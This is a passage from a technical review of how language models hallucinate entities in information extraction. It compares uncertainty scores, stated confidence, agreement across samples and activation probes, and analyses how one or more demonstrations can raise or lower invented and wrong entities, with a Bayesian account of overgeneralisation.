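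$$u_i^{\text{CCP}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{k \in E} p(k \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_{k \in E \cup C} p(k \mid x_{<i})}$$

This way, a model's hesitation between two words for the same thing does not count as uncertainty. Another score, SAR, multiplies the likelihood score by the change in the sentence's meaning when the token is removed. The last, Focus, ignores everything except keywords such as names and nouns:

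$$u_i^{\text{Focus}} = \mathbb{1}[x_i \text{ is a keyword}]\,(h_i + 0.9\,r_i)$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* combines the token's own likelihood and entropy, adjusted for how common the word is, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is uncertainty carried over from the earlier tokens the model attended to most. Uncertainty about a club name early in a sentence can therefore raise the score of the city that follows it.

The results below use probabilities from Llama3-8B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Precision and recall are measured at the threshold with the highest F1.

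| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

Claim-conditioned probability got its best F1 by flagging every entity in the dataset. SAR missed many invented names because removing one word from a name such as "Santa Cruz" hardly changes the meaning of a sentence. Focus did best, but partly because it flags names in general, including correct ones, and names are hallucinated more often than other words. Flagging names in general would be little help in extraction, where nearly every output is a name.

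ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but 17 other models computed the probabilities from the finished text. The test therefore measures how improbable the text was for those models, not how uncertain ChatGPT was when writing it.

Zheng and colleagues used the extracting model's own probabilities. Their best overall score, span probability, is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in a name. If *T<sub>e</sub>* is the set of tokens in entity *e*:

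$$C_{\text{span}}(e) = \Bigl(\prod_{i \in T_e} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Bigr)^{1/|T_e|}$$

If "Geneva" consisted of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its span probability would be 0.6. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors of every kind, including wrong types and boundaries, in the output of the smaller model:

| Signal | Company filings | Financial news | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
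| Probability of the whole output | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Span probability | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the type label | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The probability of the whole output worked best on filings, which resembled the training data, and worst of the three useful signals on the other texts. Zheng and colleagues think the output format is responsible. Most tokens in a structured list are brackets, quotation marks and field names. The model predicts these with near certainty on any input, so they mask the uncertainty about the names.

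Span probability gave mixed results for fabricated names in particular. The lowest-scoring third of entities contained 67% of the fabricated names on tweets and 61% on filings. On financial news, where this model fabricated names most often, it contained only 39%, slightly more than the 33% expected by chance.

*The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* reports a failed attempt to find a probability cut-off that separates correct extractions from wrong ones. Some correct extractions had very low probabilities and some wrong ones had high probabilities, so no single cut-off works well.

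Span probability takes almost no computation, but the developer needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Qian could not test this signal because the services used in the study removed those probabilities.

### Stated confidence

A developer without token probabilities can ask the model to rate its confidence in each entity from 0 to 100. To test such ratings, researchers sort the *N* entities into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its entities that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of entities *n<sub>b</sub>* in each bin *b*:

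$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

In Qian's results, more than 97% of the confidence ratings were between 80 and 100, and the calibration error ranged from 0.53 to 0.94. An error of 0.80 would result, for example, if a model rated 100 entities at 90% and only 10 were correct. GPT-6.1-Sol was no better calibrated than the cheaper models.

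Qian recalculated the error using the annotators' judgements, so that relevant entities missing from the gold annotation no longer counted as wrong. The stated ratings were still far too high, so the narrow gold annotation is not the main reason for the error.

Ratings that are too high can still be useful if correct entities get higher ratings than wrong ones. DeepSeek rated correct entities only slightly higher, and its ratings no longer correlated with correctness once Qian controlled for how often a name occurred in the report. GLM's ratings were more informative for hacker groups, where they helped identify the group responsible for the attack.

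### Agreement across repeated samples

Another method is to run the same prompt several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The confidence score for an entity is the share of the *K* runs that return it:

$$C_{\text{agree}}(e) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[e \in \hat{E}_k]$$

Here *Ê<sub>k</sub>* is the list from run *k*. If "Chen" appears in all five runs and "Geneva" in two, their scores are 1.0 and 0.4. Qian's and Zheng's groups both used five runs.

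Agreement is much better calibrated than stated confidence or span probability. For vulnerabilities, Qian found a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.21 for agreement, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 for stated confidence. In the financial texts, the smaller model's error was 0.10 to 0.12 for agreement, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 for span probability.

Qian also ranked the entities by each signal and compared the precision of the top 30% with the precision of the full list. The table shows the gain in percentage points, along with the gain from simply counting how often the name occurs in the report:

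| Model and entity type | Stated confidence | Agreement | Count in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, hacker groups | +4.2 | +17.9 | +36.7 |
| DeepSeek, vulnerabilities | +6.3 | +11.8 | +8.4 |
| DeepSeek, attack techniques | +6.6 | +15.3 | −3.4 |
| GLM, hacker groups | +31.9 | +22.5 | +34.0 |
| GLM, vulnerabilities | +10.9 | +13.1 | +8.2 |
| GLM, attack techniques | +7.6 | +15.7 | −6.3 |

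Agreement is the only signal that gained more than 10 points every time. Counting works better for hacker groups, since a report on an attack names the attacker repeatedly. Counting fails for attack techniques because models return catalogue names that the report may not use.

These gains matter most to analysts with limited time. In a simulation, reviewing the 20% of vulnerabilities with the highest agreement was enough to find 96% of the correct ones. But for hacker groups, 11 of the first 13 entities in the ranking were wrong.

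The main weakness of agreement between runs is that a model can repeat the same mistake every time. On tweets, Zheng and colleagues' model mislabelled prominent capitalised words as people or organisations in all five runs. On news and tweets, the entities with the highest agreement were correct less often than their scores implied.

Overgeneralisation could escape detection in the same way, because all the runs use the same demonstration and a wrong rule taken from it could affect every run. A name copied from the demonstration could also recur each time. Using a different demonstration in each run might reveal both problems, but neither study tried this. Each extra run also adds to the cost.

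### Sentences inserted into the reports

Qian tested whether confidence tracks the truth by adding one false sentence to a report and running the extraction again. There were 45 test cases for each of the two cheaper models:

| Inserted sentence | Response counted | DeepSeek | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links another vulnerability to the attack | Model links it too | 95.6% | 100% |
| Blames another organisation | Model accepts this | 73.3% | 95.6% |
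| Retracts the true vulnerability | Model drops it | 34.1% | 76.2% |
| Mentions a fake vulnerability and marks it as unrelated | Model links it to the attack | 26.7% | 4.5% |

The fake entities received about the same stated confidence as the true ones, averaging 98.0 for DeepSeek and 85.6 for GLM. Their average agreement score was 0.89. Qian concludes that confidence is useful for deciding what to review first but not for establishing what is true.

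That conclusion is sound, but most of these responses are not extraction errors. If a report states that attackers used a vulnerability, a faithful extraction includes it, even if the report is wrong. The models went against the text only in the last row, and that error is a background mention because the name was in the report. The test shows that these signals do not detect false statements in a source, but it does not measure how well they detect names that are absent from the source.

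Asking a model to check its own answers did not reliably identify wrongly extracted names. DeepSeek classified 92.5% of these names as related to the attack, almost the same as the 93.3% for correct ones. GLM did better, classifying 50.1% of the wrong names and 87.1% of the correct ones as related.

### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and estimates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. With activations **h** at token *i* in layer *ℓ*, learned weights **w** and a constant *b*, the estimate is:

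$$p_i = \sigma\left(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The probe runs while the model writes and adds almost no computation, so it can flag a name as soon as it appears. But the probe needs access to the model's internals and a large set of labelled examples.

For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet create the labels by searching the web for the names, dates and citations in long answers. The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and in a test with planted errors, the procedure found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

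The researchers trained a linear probe and a stronger version that also adds small trainable weights, known as LoRA adapters, to the model. They compared both with scores based on uncertainty, including semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of an answer varies across repeated samples. The table gives AUROC for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters:

| Signal | Long answers, 8B | Long answers, 70B | Trivia answers, 8B | Trivia answers, 70B |
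|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The probes did clearly better on long answers, but plain entropy did slightly better than the linear probe on short trivia answers from the smaller model. Entries in an extracted list are also short, so the probes' advantage may not carry over to extraction.

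*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that scores based on output confidence had a higher AUROC than activation probes in all six models with more than 410 million parameters, by as much as 0.157. The probes had one advantage in models above about 1 billion parameters, where their signal was strongest before the model had written any of its answer, when no output score exists yet.

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms when hallucinations are rare. Obeso and colleagues' best probe for the 70B model caught 72% of hallucinated entities in long answers, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If it did equally well on 1,000 extracted entities, of which 12 were hallucinated, as in Qian's estimate, it would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 99 correct entities. If 50 were hallucinated, it would catch 36 and wrongly flag 95.

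Performance can also drop outside the original test conditions. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used one probe to locate claims in Gemma-3-12B's output and another to judge them. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. In live use, it had to rely on the claim boundaries set by the first probe and on activations from a further-trained model. Under these conditions, the system had 85% precision and 56% recall.

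Both systems check names against facts about the world. Obeso and colleagues note that they did not train their probes to detect conflicts with a supplied text, so such a probe, like a second model, might accept "Milan" for the sentence about Inter.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained probes for faithfulness instead. A separate "observer" model processes a source text followed by a continuation, and the probe uses the observer's activations at the final full stop. This works even if the model that wrote the continuation is available only through a commercial service. The probe's F1 score was 0.97 to 0.99 on news summaries and 0.75 on stories that end in a contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut. A method that detects new names scored 0.55 on those stories.

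Other models wrote nearly all the false statements in these tests on request, and such statements may be easier to detect than natural errors. The probe also evaluates whole sentences, so it would need changes to evaluate single names in a list.

The probe might also miss copied entities. When O'Neill and colleagues ran it on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages it scored as least likely to contain hallucinations were full of repeated phrases. A name copied from the demonstration repeats something earlier in the prompt, so the probe might give it a low hallucination score too. Removing the demonstration from the text given to the observer model would avoid this.

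The signal a probe uses to detect an error can be one that doesn't cause it. O'Neill and colleagues tested for a causal role by adding the probe's direction to a small model's activations, which raised the share of summaries with hallucinations to 86%. Subtracting the direction brought the share to 35%, but 84% of the summaries then contained repeated text. In *Detection Without Correction*, similar changes to seven models corrected none of the hallucinations.

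Probes and other trained detectors may also need examples from the task itself. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on answers that had to match the output of a software tool, a task that, like extraction, has a fixed source. Detectors trained on general hallucination datasets did poorly, and training on examples from the task closed much of the gap.

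## What adding demonstrations does to the number of hallucinated entities

Adding demonstrations usually makes extraction more accurate, and the number of hallucinated entities fell in one experiment that used up to ten demonstrations. But a single demonstration can make a model return several times as many wrong entities, because it starts to answer in cases where it used to leave entities out. Most researchers who vary the number of demonstrations report only precision, recall and F1, which do not show how many of the wrong entities were invented.

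### Three genetics datasets

Kodikara and Verspoor ran the experiment with up to ten demonstrations on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now several generations old. They wrote prompts with 0, 1, 5 and 10 demonstrations, which they drew at random from the training texts of three datasets. Each prompt also had an instruction, an annotation guideline and a description of the output format. For the Spanish dataset, they wrote one set of prompts in English and another in Spanish.

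| Dataset | Task | F1 with one demonstration, compared with none | Main kind of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenoVarDis | Find genes, mutations and diseases in Spanish abstracts | Higher | Over-generated mentions |
| TBGA | Find gene-disease pairs in short English texts | Slightly lower | Fabrications |
| Variome | Find entities and their relations in English texts on colorectal cancer | Higher | Both |

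The number of hallucinated instances decreased as Kodikara and Verspoor added demonstrations. They describe this as an overall trend and do not separately discuss how one demonstration compared with none on each dataset.

On GenoVarDis, the model very rarely fabricated entities except with the zero-shot Spanish prompt, where it fabricated a great many. It also printed character positions instead of names most often with that prompt. A single demonstration shows the model that the answer should be a name, so it can eliminate these formatting errors without making the model any less likely to invent a gene.

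The Spanish instruction explains the over-generated mentions. It told the model to list each entity as many times as the text mentions it, and models are bad at counting, so they tend to repeat entities too often. A user who merged duplicates would have seen few hallucinated entities on GenoVarDis, except with the one bad prompt.

The TBGA result is more relevant to overgeneralisation. Every text in the training data comes with exactly one gene-disease pair, so ten demonstrations suggest that every text contains a pair, just as one does. If a model applied this pattern to a text with no pair, more demonstrations of the same kind would not correct it. TBGA was the only one of the three datasets on which F1 was highest without demonstrations, but it was also the only one scored purely on relations, which may explain the result instead.

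Kodikara and Verspoor discarded hallucinated instances before calculating precision, so their precision scores do not reflect fabrications. Without demonstrations, precision was higher than recall, even though the Spanish zero-shot prompt produced the most fabrications. Someone who looked only at the precision scores could conclude that this prompt produced few.

### One demonstration compared with none

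*Effectiveness of Cross-linguistic Extraction of Genetic Information using Generative Large Language Models* (Kodikara and Verspoor, 2024) gives separate results for each prompt in an earlier experiment on the same Spanish texts. Their program again removed every name it could not find in the text, so the false positives below are names that do occur there, such as background mentions or names with the wrong type. The gold annotation for the 136 test texts has about 2,100 entities.

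| Prompt | English prompt: correct | English prompt: false positives | Spanish prompt: correct | Spanish prompt: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 570 | 1,716 | 550 | 1,246 |
| One | 1,057 | 1,103 | 1,039 | 1,373 |
| One, with guideline | 1,095 | 1,501 | 1,016 | 1,128 |
| Two, with guideline | 1,049 | 1,236 | 1,122 | 1,604 |
| Five, with guideline | 1,123 | 1,199 | 1,191 | 1,416 |
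| Ten, with guideline | 1,127 | 1,214 | 1,186 | 1,361 |
| Twenty, with guideline | 1,003 | 686 | 939 | 659 |

With one demonstration, the number of correct entities nearly doubled in both languages. False positives fell by 36% with the English prompt but rose by 10% with the Spanish one. These changes can't be attributed to the demonstration alone, because the zero-shot prompts also lacked the description of the output format that all the other prompts had.

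Much of this may be noise, judging by the differences between the other rows. Adding a guideline to the one-shot prompt raised false positives by 398 in English and lowered them by 245 in Spanish. Adding a second demonstration then lowered them in English and raised them in Spanish. All of these changes are larger than the rise of 127 in Spanish from zero to one demonstration.

With twenty demonstrations, false positives fell by almost half, but the model also found fewer correct entities. In English, it returned 1,689 names, down from 2,341 with ten demonstrations. Part of the improvement in precision therefore came from returning fewer names.

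A larger benchmark shows the opposite effect, in which a demonstration makes the lists much longer. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, tested three general-purpose models with zero, one and five demonstrations. Two of their datasets require named entity extraction, one for chemicals and one for diseases. The table gives F1 out of 100:

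| Dataset | Model | Zero | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | GPT-3.5 | 62.7 | 71.3 | 72.3 |
| Chemicals | GPT-4 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 79.8 |
| Chemicals | LLaMA 2 13B | 39.4 | 62.8 | 55.3 |
| Diseases | GPT-3.5 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 43.1 |
| Diseases | GPT-4 | 58.3 | 59.9 | 63.9 |
| Diseases | LLaMA 2 13B | 22.1 | 38.1 | 48.5 |

The first demonstration raised F1 in all six cases. Going from one demonstration to five raised it in three cases and lowered it in the other three.

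Chen and colleagues also categorised the errors on the disease dataset, which has 960 gold entities. One demonstration barely changed the errors made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With one demonstration, LLaMA 2 found 449 of the diseases instead of 148, but it also returned more wrong entities and more names with the wrong boundaries.

The F1 scores make it possible to estimate how many more. F1 can be written in terms of the number of entities a model returns:

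$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{\text{returned} + \text{gold}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{returned} = \frac{2\,TP}{F_1} - \text{gold}$$

If the F1 scores and the error counts come from the same outputs, LLaMA 2 returned about 379 entities without a demonstration, about 231 of them wrong, and about 1,396 with one demonstration, about 947 of them wrong. The same calculation for a fine-tuned model gives 112 wrong entities, close to the 111 that Chen and colleagues counted.

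One demonstration roughly tripled the number of correct entities and quadrupled the number of wrong ones. Precision fell from about 39% to 32%, but F1 rose because the model missed far fewer diseases. The model could have overgeneralised by learning from the demonstration that every text contains diseases, or the demonstration could simply have led the model to attempt the task more often. Chen and colleagues' category of wrong entities does not separate invented diseases from other terms in the text.

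In the benchmark, Chen and colleagues count responses that fail to address the prompt as hallucinations. In a task where models assign topics to cancer papers, LLaMA 2 gave 102 such responses without a demonstration and none with one. In one of them, the model asked the user for the list of relevant topics. The drop shows that a demonstration helped the model follow the task, but it doesn't show whether demonstrations affect the number of invented names.

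None of these results shows that one demonstration produces more fabricated names than none when the rest of the prompt is unchanged, which would be good evidence that demonstrations can cause them. The closest results are the rise in wrong entities from LLaMA 2, which may or may not include invented names, and the small rise in false positives with the Spanish prompt, which are counted without invented names.

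### Several demonstrations compared with none

Studies that start at several demonstrations cannot show what a single one does, but they do show that adding demonstrations can increase errors. Most report only precision *P* and recall *R*, which can be converted into the number of wrong entities for every 100 in the gold annotation:

$$\text{wrong per 100 gold} = 100 \times \frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

For example, a model with 50% precision and 80% recall returns 80 correct and 80 wrong entities for every 100 in the gold annotation. The formula is exact if precision and recall are calculated over all the texts pooled together.

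Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested three models on reports about cyberattacks, which averaged about 3,000 words. Their scores, converted in this way, give the following numbers of wrong entities:

| Entity type | Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker groups | GPT-4o | 13 | 16 |
| Hacker groups | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 18 |
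| Hacker groups | Mistral Large 2 | 11 | 18 |
| Vulnerabilities | GPT-4o | 43 | 32 |
| Vulnerabilities | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 | 30 |
| Vulnerabilities | Mistral Large 2 | 35 | 24 |
| Attack methods | GPT-4o | 67 | 98 |
| Attack methods | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 32 |
| Attack methods | Mistral Large 2 | 41 | 42 |

For every model, demonstrations reduced the number of wrong vulnerabilities but increased the number of wrong hacker groups. Only GPT-4o changed much on attack methods, where it did considerably worse.

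The errors on hacker groups differ in kind from LLaMA 2's. Precision equals recall for all three models, as happens when a model names one group per report and the gold annotation also has one. With demonstrations, the models chose the wrong group more often but did not name more groups. Recall fell from 0.89 to 0.82 for Gemini and Mistral.

That drop is less certain than it looks. Mezzi and colleagues set aside 30% of their 350 reports for testing, so seven points are about seven reports. It is unclear whether the zero-shot scores come from the same reports. When they ran the few-shot prompt ten times, Gemini's score was 0.84, which is closer to the zero-shot result.

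The demonstrations that Mezzi and colleagues show are also unusual. Each matches a short phrase to a type of attack, such as "watering hole attack" to "drive-by compromise", rather than a whole report to a complete answer. If all the demonstrations were like this, they gave the models no information about how to choose a hacker group.

Mezzi and colleagues did not count hallucinated entities. They blame many of the errors on irrelevant information in the reports, which often mention other groups and earlier attacks. This explanation fits Qian's later finding that most wrong entities in these reports are background mentions.

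*Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* uses many more demonstrations, up to 500. F1 generally rose with the number of demonstrations, and with hundreds of them the best models matched or beat a smaller model trained on thousands of annotated sentences. The table shows wrong entities per 100 gold entities on social media posts, again converted from precision and recall. The demonstrations were chosen at random and were the same for every post.

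| Model | 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 73 | 62 | 56 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85 | 95 | 45 | 39 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 114 | 122 | 66 | 62 | 78 |

For two of the three models, DeepSeek and Qwen, wrong entities became slightly more common with five demonstrations and much less common with ten. Recall also rose with five, from 55% to 61% for DeepSeek and from 49% to 62% for Qwen. A few demonstrations seem to have made these models more likely to mark text as an entity, as happened with LLaMA 2, though the effect was far smaller.

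The number of errors can change a lot while F1 changes little. The smallest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, had F1 scores of 29, 32, 32 and 36 with 200, 300, 400 and 500 demonstrations on the same posts. For every 100 gold entities, it produced 19, 87, 26 and 7 wrong ones, respectively. With 300 demonstrations the model marked many more entities, and the gain in recall made up for the loss of precision.

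Few of these wrong entities are likely to be fabricated. The models had to repeat each sentence and put tags around the names, so to fabricate a name they would have had to change the sentence. The study does not count such changes. It describes a different common error, in which models tag capitalised background mentions such as "Table 1" or "The University".

Demonstrations do not always help, even with a strong model. Hiltmann, Dröge and colleagues (2025), in *NER4all or Context is All You Need*, had GPT-4o extract people, organisations and places from a 1921 travel guide to Berlin. Precision and recall were better without demonstrations than with a few randomly chosen ones. Demonstrations began to help only when the prompt included about 16.

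Two features of this experiment may explain the result. Hiltmann and colleagues found that describing the historical setting and giving the model a suitable role greatly improved extraction, so a well-written prompt may have left demonstrations little to add. The guide also mixes ordinary prose with long lists, such as the stops on bus routes. A demonstration taken from a list would show many place names in a row and no people, a pattern that poorly fits a page about the city's history. A model that applied the pattern there would be overgeneralising, but lower precision and recall are not enough to establish that this happened.

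### Why the number of demonstrations cannot identify a cause

Adding a demonstration changes several things about a prompt at once. The demonstration in the running example, "Maria Lopez joined Acme in Lisbon", affects at least four things that could change the number of hallucinated entities:

- Format: the model sees that each answer is a type followed by a name, so it is less likely to return character positions or a comment on the task.
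- Willingness to answer: the model sees a sentence with three answers, so it may be less likely to return an empty list.
- Task definition: the model sees that a company counts as an organisation and that the verb "joined" is not part of any name.
- Available names: "Maria Lopez", "Acme" and "Lisbon" are now in the prompt, where the model can copy them.

The first and third changes should reduce errors. The second can reduce missed entities while adding wrong ones, and the fourth makes copied entities possible. A total count combines these effects, so it can fall even when the model invents more names.

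Suppose a model produces 100 hallucinated entities without demonstrations, of which 90 are character positions and 10 are names recalled from training. With one demonstration, it produces 40, of which 5 are positions, 10 are recalled names and 25 are names copied from the demonstration. The total falls by 60%, but the number of hallucinated names rises from 10 to 35. A researcher who reported only the totals would conclude that the demonstration had reduced hallucination.

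Changes in the task definition can be just as hard to interpret. On Variome, Kodikara and Verspoor found that the model extracted a wider range of entity types as they added demonstrations, including patient groups and body parts. A model that looks for more types will return more names, so it can make more errors even if it is no more likely to get any single name wrong.

The decrease in hallucinated entities from one demonstration to ten is equally ambiguous. If overgeneralisation causes hallucinated entities, we would expect this decrease, because on a Bayesian account varied demonstrations rule out patterns that fit only one of them. But more demonstrations also make the format clearer, show more of the annotators' conventions and increase the chance that one of them resembles the new input. Kodikara and Verspoor attribute the improvement to learning from the examples in general, and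 they did not design their experiment to separate these effects.

The choice of demonstrations can matter more than their number. In the many-shot study, five random demonstrations raised DeepSeek-V3's F1 on news text from about 65 to 70. Using the five training sentences most similar to each input instead gave an F1 of 84. A random sample needed between 50 and 100 demonstrations to reach that level.

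A demonstration similar to the input is not always better than a fixed one. When Chen and colleagues chose the most similar training example for each input, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored lower on both of the study's entity datasets than when they were given the same single demonstration every time. The study does not establish why. A close match might encourage a model to follow the demonstration too literally, or the fixed demonstration might have been a good one.

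The choice of demonstration particularly affects one-shot results because the prompt contains only one example. With 100 demonstrations, the peculiarities of any one have little influence. If the single example happens to contain no people, or 20 genes, the result may reflect that example more than one-shot prompting itself. Researchers would need to repeat the test with many different single demonstrations to tell the two apart.

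## How a model generalises too far from one demonstration

A single demonstration fits many rules, and a model that follows the wrong one can return entities the text does not contain. In the running example, the demonstration pairs "Maria Lopez joined Acme in Lisbon" with a person, an organisation and a place. The intended rule is "list what the text names", but the demonstration also fits "fill every type" and "give three items".

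### Rules that fit the same demonstration

The difference between these rules appears only when the new text is unlike the one in the demonstration. For "Chen resigned from the board on Tuesday", they lead to different outputs:

| Rule | Output | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| List what the text names | Chen | None |
| Fill every type | Chen, an organisation and a place | Two fabricated entities |
| Give three items | Chen and any two other items | Over-generated mentions, background mentions or fabricated entities |
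| List everything with a capital letter | Chen, Tuesday | A background mention |

Overgeneralisation therefore does not always produce fabricated names. A model that follows "give three items" can repeat "Chen" twice, and one that looks for capital letters only outputs words that appear in the text. "Fill every type" is the most harmful of these rules because it forces the model to fabricate a name whenever a type is missing from the text.

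A second demonstration can rule out all three wrong rules. For example, the prompt could also pair "Okafor spoke on Monday" with the output "person Okafor", which has one item and one type and leaves out the capitalised word "Monday". Pairing "Ivan Petrov left Globex in Oslo" with a person, an organisation and a place would rule out none of them.

The instruction may be ambiguous too. "Extract the people, organisations and places" can mean either "list what the text names" or "give at least one entity of every type", unless the instruction also specifies what to do when a type is missing.

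### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an influential account of how a model selects among the tasks a prompt might represent.

Most documents in a language model's training data keep to one subject and format. A Wikipedia biography, for example, typically gives a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is processing. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 infers a link between names and nationalities, and its most probable next word is "Polish".

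In mathematical terms, the model's prediction is an average over all possible concepts:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

Each concept contributes a prediction, weighted by the concept's probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this weight depends on how common the concept was in training and how well it fits the prompt. The inference is implicit, meaning the model behaves as if it made this calculation, although nobody programmed it to.

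Xie and colleagues proved that, in an idealised model of text, predictions become as accurate as possible as the number of demonstrations grows without limit. The proof requires the demonstrations to distinguish the right concept, *θ\**, from every rival concept *θ*:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Here *k* is the number of tokens in a demonstration, and KL<sub>j</sub> measures how much the two concepts differ in their predictions for token *j*. The terms on the right represent noise. A prompt joins unrelated examples, which ordinary documents rarely do, and this makes the concept harder to infer.

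Suppose the rules "list what the text names" and "fill every type" differ only in how they treat a missing type. If every demonstration names all three types, both rules predict the same tokens, so the left side is zero and no number of such demonstrations can meet the condition. Demonstrations with a type missing add to the left side because the two rules predict different outputs for them.

Xie and colleagues also trained small models on synthetic text. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In some settings, though, the models did better with no examples than with a few, as GPT-3 sometimes does.

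The theory is less useful for one-shot prompts, since its main result concerns an unlimited number of demonstrations. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes several later versions with weaker assumptions. In one of them, the upper bound on the error is log(*N*)/*τ*, where *N* is the number of components in the model of text and *τ* is the length of the context. Halving the context doubles the bound, so it guarantees little for a short prompt with one demonstration.

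### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to only two rules. Before any demonstration, "fill every type" has a probability of 0.05 and "list what the text names" has 0.95. Suppose also that 20% of ordinary texts name entities of all three types.

Under "list what the text names", an output has all three types 20% of the time. Under "fill every type", it always does. After *n* demonstrations with full outputs, the probability of "fill every type" is:

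$$p(\text{fill} \mid n) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^{\,n}}$$

| Full demonstrations | Probability of "fill every type" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 5 | 99.4% |

A demonstration with an empty field reduces the probability of the "fill every type" rule to zero, because that rule would never leave a field empty. In this illustration, the variety of demonstrations matters more than their number, since one with an empty field eliminates the wrong rule even if five similar demonstrations had made it almost certain.

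The output also depends on how the model selects words. If it samples from its probabilities, it would fill every type about a fifth of the time after one full demonstration. If it always takes the most probable option, it would still answer correctly after one full demonstration but start to fabricate entities after two.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the "fill every type" rule has a starting probability of 1% instead of 5%, one full demonstration raises it to only 4.8%. If it starts at 20%, the same demonstration raises it to 56%. If 80% of ordinary texts name all three types, a full output is likely even without the rule, so the probability rises from 5% to just 6%.

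Eliminating a rule with a single demonstration also assumes that the rule has no exceptions. Suppose someone following "fill every type" leaves a field empty 1% of the time, perhaps by accident. Five full demonstrations and one partly empty one would then leave the rule with a probability of about 66%. A second partly empty demonstration would cut this to about 2%. Variety among the demonstrations still matters most, but one exception may not be enough to outweigh many similar examples.

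A more serious problem is that the calculation uses only the outputs as evidence. The sentence about Maria Lopez names a person, an organisation and a place. If the model also took the sentence into account, both rules would predict the output equally well, so the probability of "fill every type" would stay at 5%, however many full demonstrations the model processed.

The rise to 21% therefore requires the model to rely much more on the form of the outputs than on whether the inputs support them. There is some evidence for this behaviour. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which models could largely ignore the relationship between inputs and labels in their demonstrations. But a partly empty demonstration is evidence against "fill every type" whether or not the model uses the input,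 so the prediction for that case is the safer of the two.

Language models may not be Bayesian learners. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which requires a learner's current prediction to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after receiving more data of the same kind. A learner that expects its estimate to rise should already have raised it. A violation is a good reason to distrust exact figures such as 21%, but a weaker reason to doubt the prediction about variety, because almost any system that learns from examples should be less likely to follow a rule after an example that breaks it.

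### Which rule a model follows when several fit

The available experiments on ambiguous examples, non-entities and refusals to answer used models released between 2020 and 2023, which are now several generations old. These experiments are more useful for identifying possible effects than for estimating how large those effects are in current models.

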